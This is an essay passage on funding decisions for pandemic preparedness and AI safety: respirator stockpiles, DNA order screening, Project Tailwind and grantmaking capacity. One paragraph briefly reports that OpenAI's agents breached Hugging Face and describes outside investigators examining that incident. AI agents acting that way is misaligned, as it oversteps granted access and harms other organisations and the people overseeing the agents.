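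The break-even test suggests that donors shouldn't buy the whole stockpile themselves. Suppose a severe pandemic would kill 20 million Americans, and the respirators would prevent a tenth of those deaths. The $1.5 billion would save 300,000 lives through health programmes, so the stockpile needs at least a 15 percent chance of being used in such a pandemic before it wears out. It would need only a 3 percent chance if it prevented half of the deaths, perhaps by keeping food and power supplies running. For a government that values a life at $7 million, a chance of about 1 in 9,000 would be enough, even if the respirators prevented only a tenth of the deaths.

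This makes a good case for policy work. If the pandemic has a 3 percent chance of happening and the respirators would prevent a tenth of the deaths, the stockpile saves 60,000 lives in expectation, at $25,000 each. A $1 million campaign with a 1 percent chance of persuading the government to buy it would save 600 lives in expectation, at about $1,700 each. The campaign's figure leaves out what the government would spend on the stockpile, and the 1 percent is a guess. Even so, someone who wants more protective equipment might sensibly pay for a white paper.

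### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Two nonprofits, SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, offer free screening software, so the main expense is staff to follow up suspicious orders. Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily. Open Philanthropy funded biosecurity work at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which started the international initiative.

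Existing screening has gaps. In a 2023 test approved by the FBI, MIT researchers obtained fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 36 of 38 suppliers. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported that screening software often missed toxins that AI had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

Further research is needed to keep DNA screening software up to date with new design tools and to find out how often suppliers fail to use it properly. A $5 million programme of test orders would have to cut the probability of a pandemic that kills 800 million people by about 1.3 in a million to be as cost-effective as GiveWell's programmes. But someone who wants dangerous DNA can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so persuading governments to require screening may do more good than improving software that careful companies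 already use.

### When to pay for delivery

Ord's argument about timing helps a donor decide which kinds of work to do early. A funder also needs to know when to stop studying a particular measure and start paying for its use. Four conditions are useful:

- **A tested measure.** Someone has shown that it works in conditions like the ones it is meant for.
- **A willing operator.** An organization has agreed to run it and has the staff to do so.
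- **A measurable target.** The funder can count something closer to the final goal than the amount spent.
- **Room for more money.** Extra money would buy more protection instead of replacing another donor's money or raising prices.

Bed nets meet all four conditions. Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) says the charity could use $4–5 billion in new funding over six years. The Global Fund's *Global Fund and GiveWell Join Forces to Accelerate Progress Against Malaria* (2026) announces an initial $55 million for malaria programmes in Africa, through an organization that already works with national governments.

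| Measure | Tested | Willing operator | Measurable target | Room for more money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | Yes | Charities and national malaria programmes | Malaria cases and deaths | Billions of dollars |
| Far-UVC | In test rooms, but not enough against infections | Some hospitals are willing to try related devices | Infections per building | For trials now, and installation if they succeed |
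| Respirators | In laboratories, but not in a severe pandemic | Hospitals and governments, with a poor record of upkeep | Workers with a respirator that fits | Over $1 billion |
| DNA screening | Partly | Many large suppliers | Share of test orders caught | Probably millions, since the software is cheap |
| Alignment methods | On current AI models | AI companies | Disputed for future models | For experiments, but there is no finished method to buy |

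A measure that fails one condition can still be a good use of money, and the condition it fails suggests what to fund next. Far-UVC needs trials that count infections. Respirators need an operator to fit them and replace old ones, and buying another million won't help without one.

### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving is trying to create the missing operators in AI safety. Its *Project Tailwind* asks people to found ambitious AI safety organizations, uses talent scouts, and pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. It argues that dangerous industries need safety institutions, such as aviation's certification authorities and accident investigators, and that AI had almost nothing similar until recently.

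These two examples differ greatly on the four conditions. Outside investigators have shown they can do some useful work on AI. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026). A new organization could aim to investigate a certain share of serious incidents and count how many of its recommendations companies adopt. Money alone won't give it access to companies, however. OpenAI brought these investigators in, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

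A certification authority would be premature if it promised that very capable models were safe, because nobody has a tested method for establishing that. Its founder would mostly be running a research group. The authority could start by certifying narrower claims, such as that a company protects its models from theft, which inspectors can check using methods from ordinary computer security.

Project Tailwind is best understood as a search for operators, and a funder can judge it on that basis fairly soon. Before making a large grant, the funder could pay a founder for six months to look for organizations that would use the service. If none agrees to take part, the founder will have learned something useful for much less than a new institution would cost.

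### Can AI safety absorb much more money?

Many people in AI safety expect AI wealth to bring in much more funding, but there may be too few people to give it away carefully. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work and will soon direct more than $1 billion a year, or at least $17–33 million each. At about $3.3 million per grant, the average for the 88 grants Coefficient Giving had listed by October, each person would handle five to ten grants a year. At $40,000 per grant, each would handle roughly 400 to 800.

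So large sums tend to produce large grants. Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of more than $20 million in 2026. It also requires fewer approvals than before, with a typical grant now needing active agreement from only one person besides its investigator. It approved the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. Speed is valuable if dangerous AI may arrive soon, but each mistake now costs more money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is still its main constraint.

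Others think grants themselves are the problem. In notes for a talk, Manifund (2025) complained that grants are slow and restrictive, and that funders base them on a project's cost instead of its value. It also mentioned "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay. Manifund has experimented with impact markets, where investors pay for a project first and a funder buys the results later if they turn out well. These markets could reward unusually good work, but the funder still has to decide what the results are worth, which is the hardest part of grantmaking in this field.

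The same notes put AI safety spending at $100–500 million a year and nonprofit spending on climate change at about $10 billion. The comparison suggests a cause can absorb at least twenty times as much. But climate donors can pay for established work such as protecting forests, whereas AI safety has few finished measures to fund, so most of its spending has to go to people and computing until researchers produce some.

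The money may mainly raise prices. If spending triples while the number of researchers grows by half, spending per researcher doubles. That could be worthwhile if it pays for important experiments. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to consider more computing and higher salaries. A higher salary adds to the field if it attracts someone from an AI company's product team, but not if it moves a researcher from one safety group to another. Funders should therefore ask grantees where their new staff came from.

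Rapid growth is also risky because the money might not last. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude had estimated 10 percent, but would have guessed higher themselves. Another suggested that the loss might matter less because safety funding would be worth much less if that happened. A funder who takes the risk seriously can spend more on computing and short projects, which are easier to cut than permanent staff.

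A funder doesn't have to spend all the new money on AI safety. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many good proposals so it can concentrate on the most important ones. Once the remaining AI grants look weaker than the alternatives, the money can go to pandemic protection or GiveWell's recommendations. A billion dollars would buy respirators for about 33 million workers, and that stockpile would be useful even if forecasts about AI proved wrong.

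### Scaling up too early

Funders who are impatient with research can make the opposite mistake of spending heavily on a measure that doesn't work. Even a measure with good early results can fail. Evidence Action, a nonprofit, ran a programme that helped poor families in Bangladesh send someone away to find work during the hungry season. Small trials had gone well, and GiveWell made it a top charity in 2017. When a larger trial found no effect, GiveWell withdrew the recommendation, and Evidence Action ended the programme in 2019.

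Evidence Action's donors found out because the organization kept measuring as it expanded. Protection against a rare catastrophe may produce no such evidence, so a useless stockpile could look like a success for twenty years. Equipment that works in a test can also fail in ordinary use. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* answers "Only if they’re used properly".

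In AI safety, a government could make the same mistake by requiring models to pass a benchmark as unreliable as R-Judge. The rule would cost companies money and give the public false confidence.

Suppose a protective measure costs $100 million to deploy and is worth $250 million if it works. If it has a 30 percent chance of working, deploying it immediately loses $25 million on average. Spending $5 million on a conclusive trial first, and deploying only if the trial succeeds, gains $40 million. If the chance is 90 percent, deploying immediately gains $125 million and testing first gains $130 million. But if waiting for the trial reduces the measure's value by 10 percent, testing first in this second case gains only about $108 million, so the funder should deploy immediately.

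A funder can often combine research and direct spending. If a hospital group wants far-UVC in 200 wards but can install it in only 100 this year, it can choose those 100 at random and compare their infections with those in the wards still waiting.
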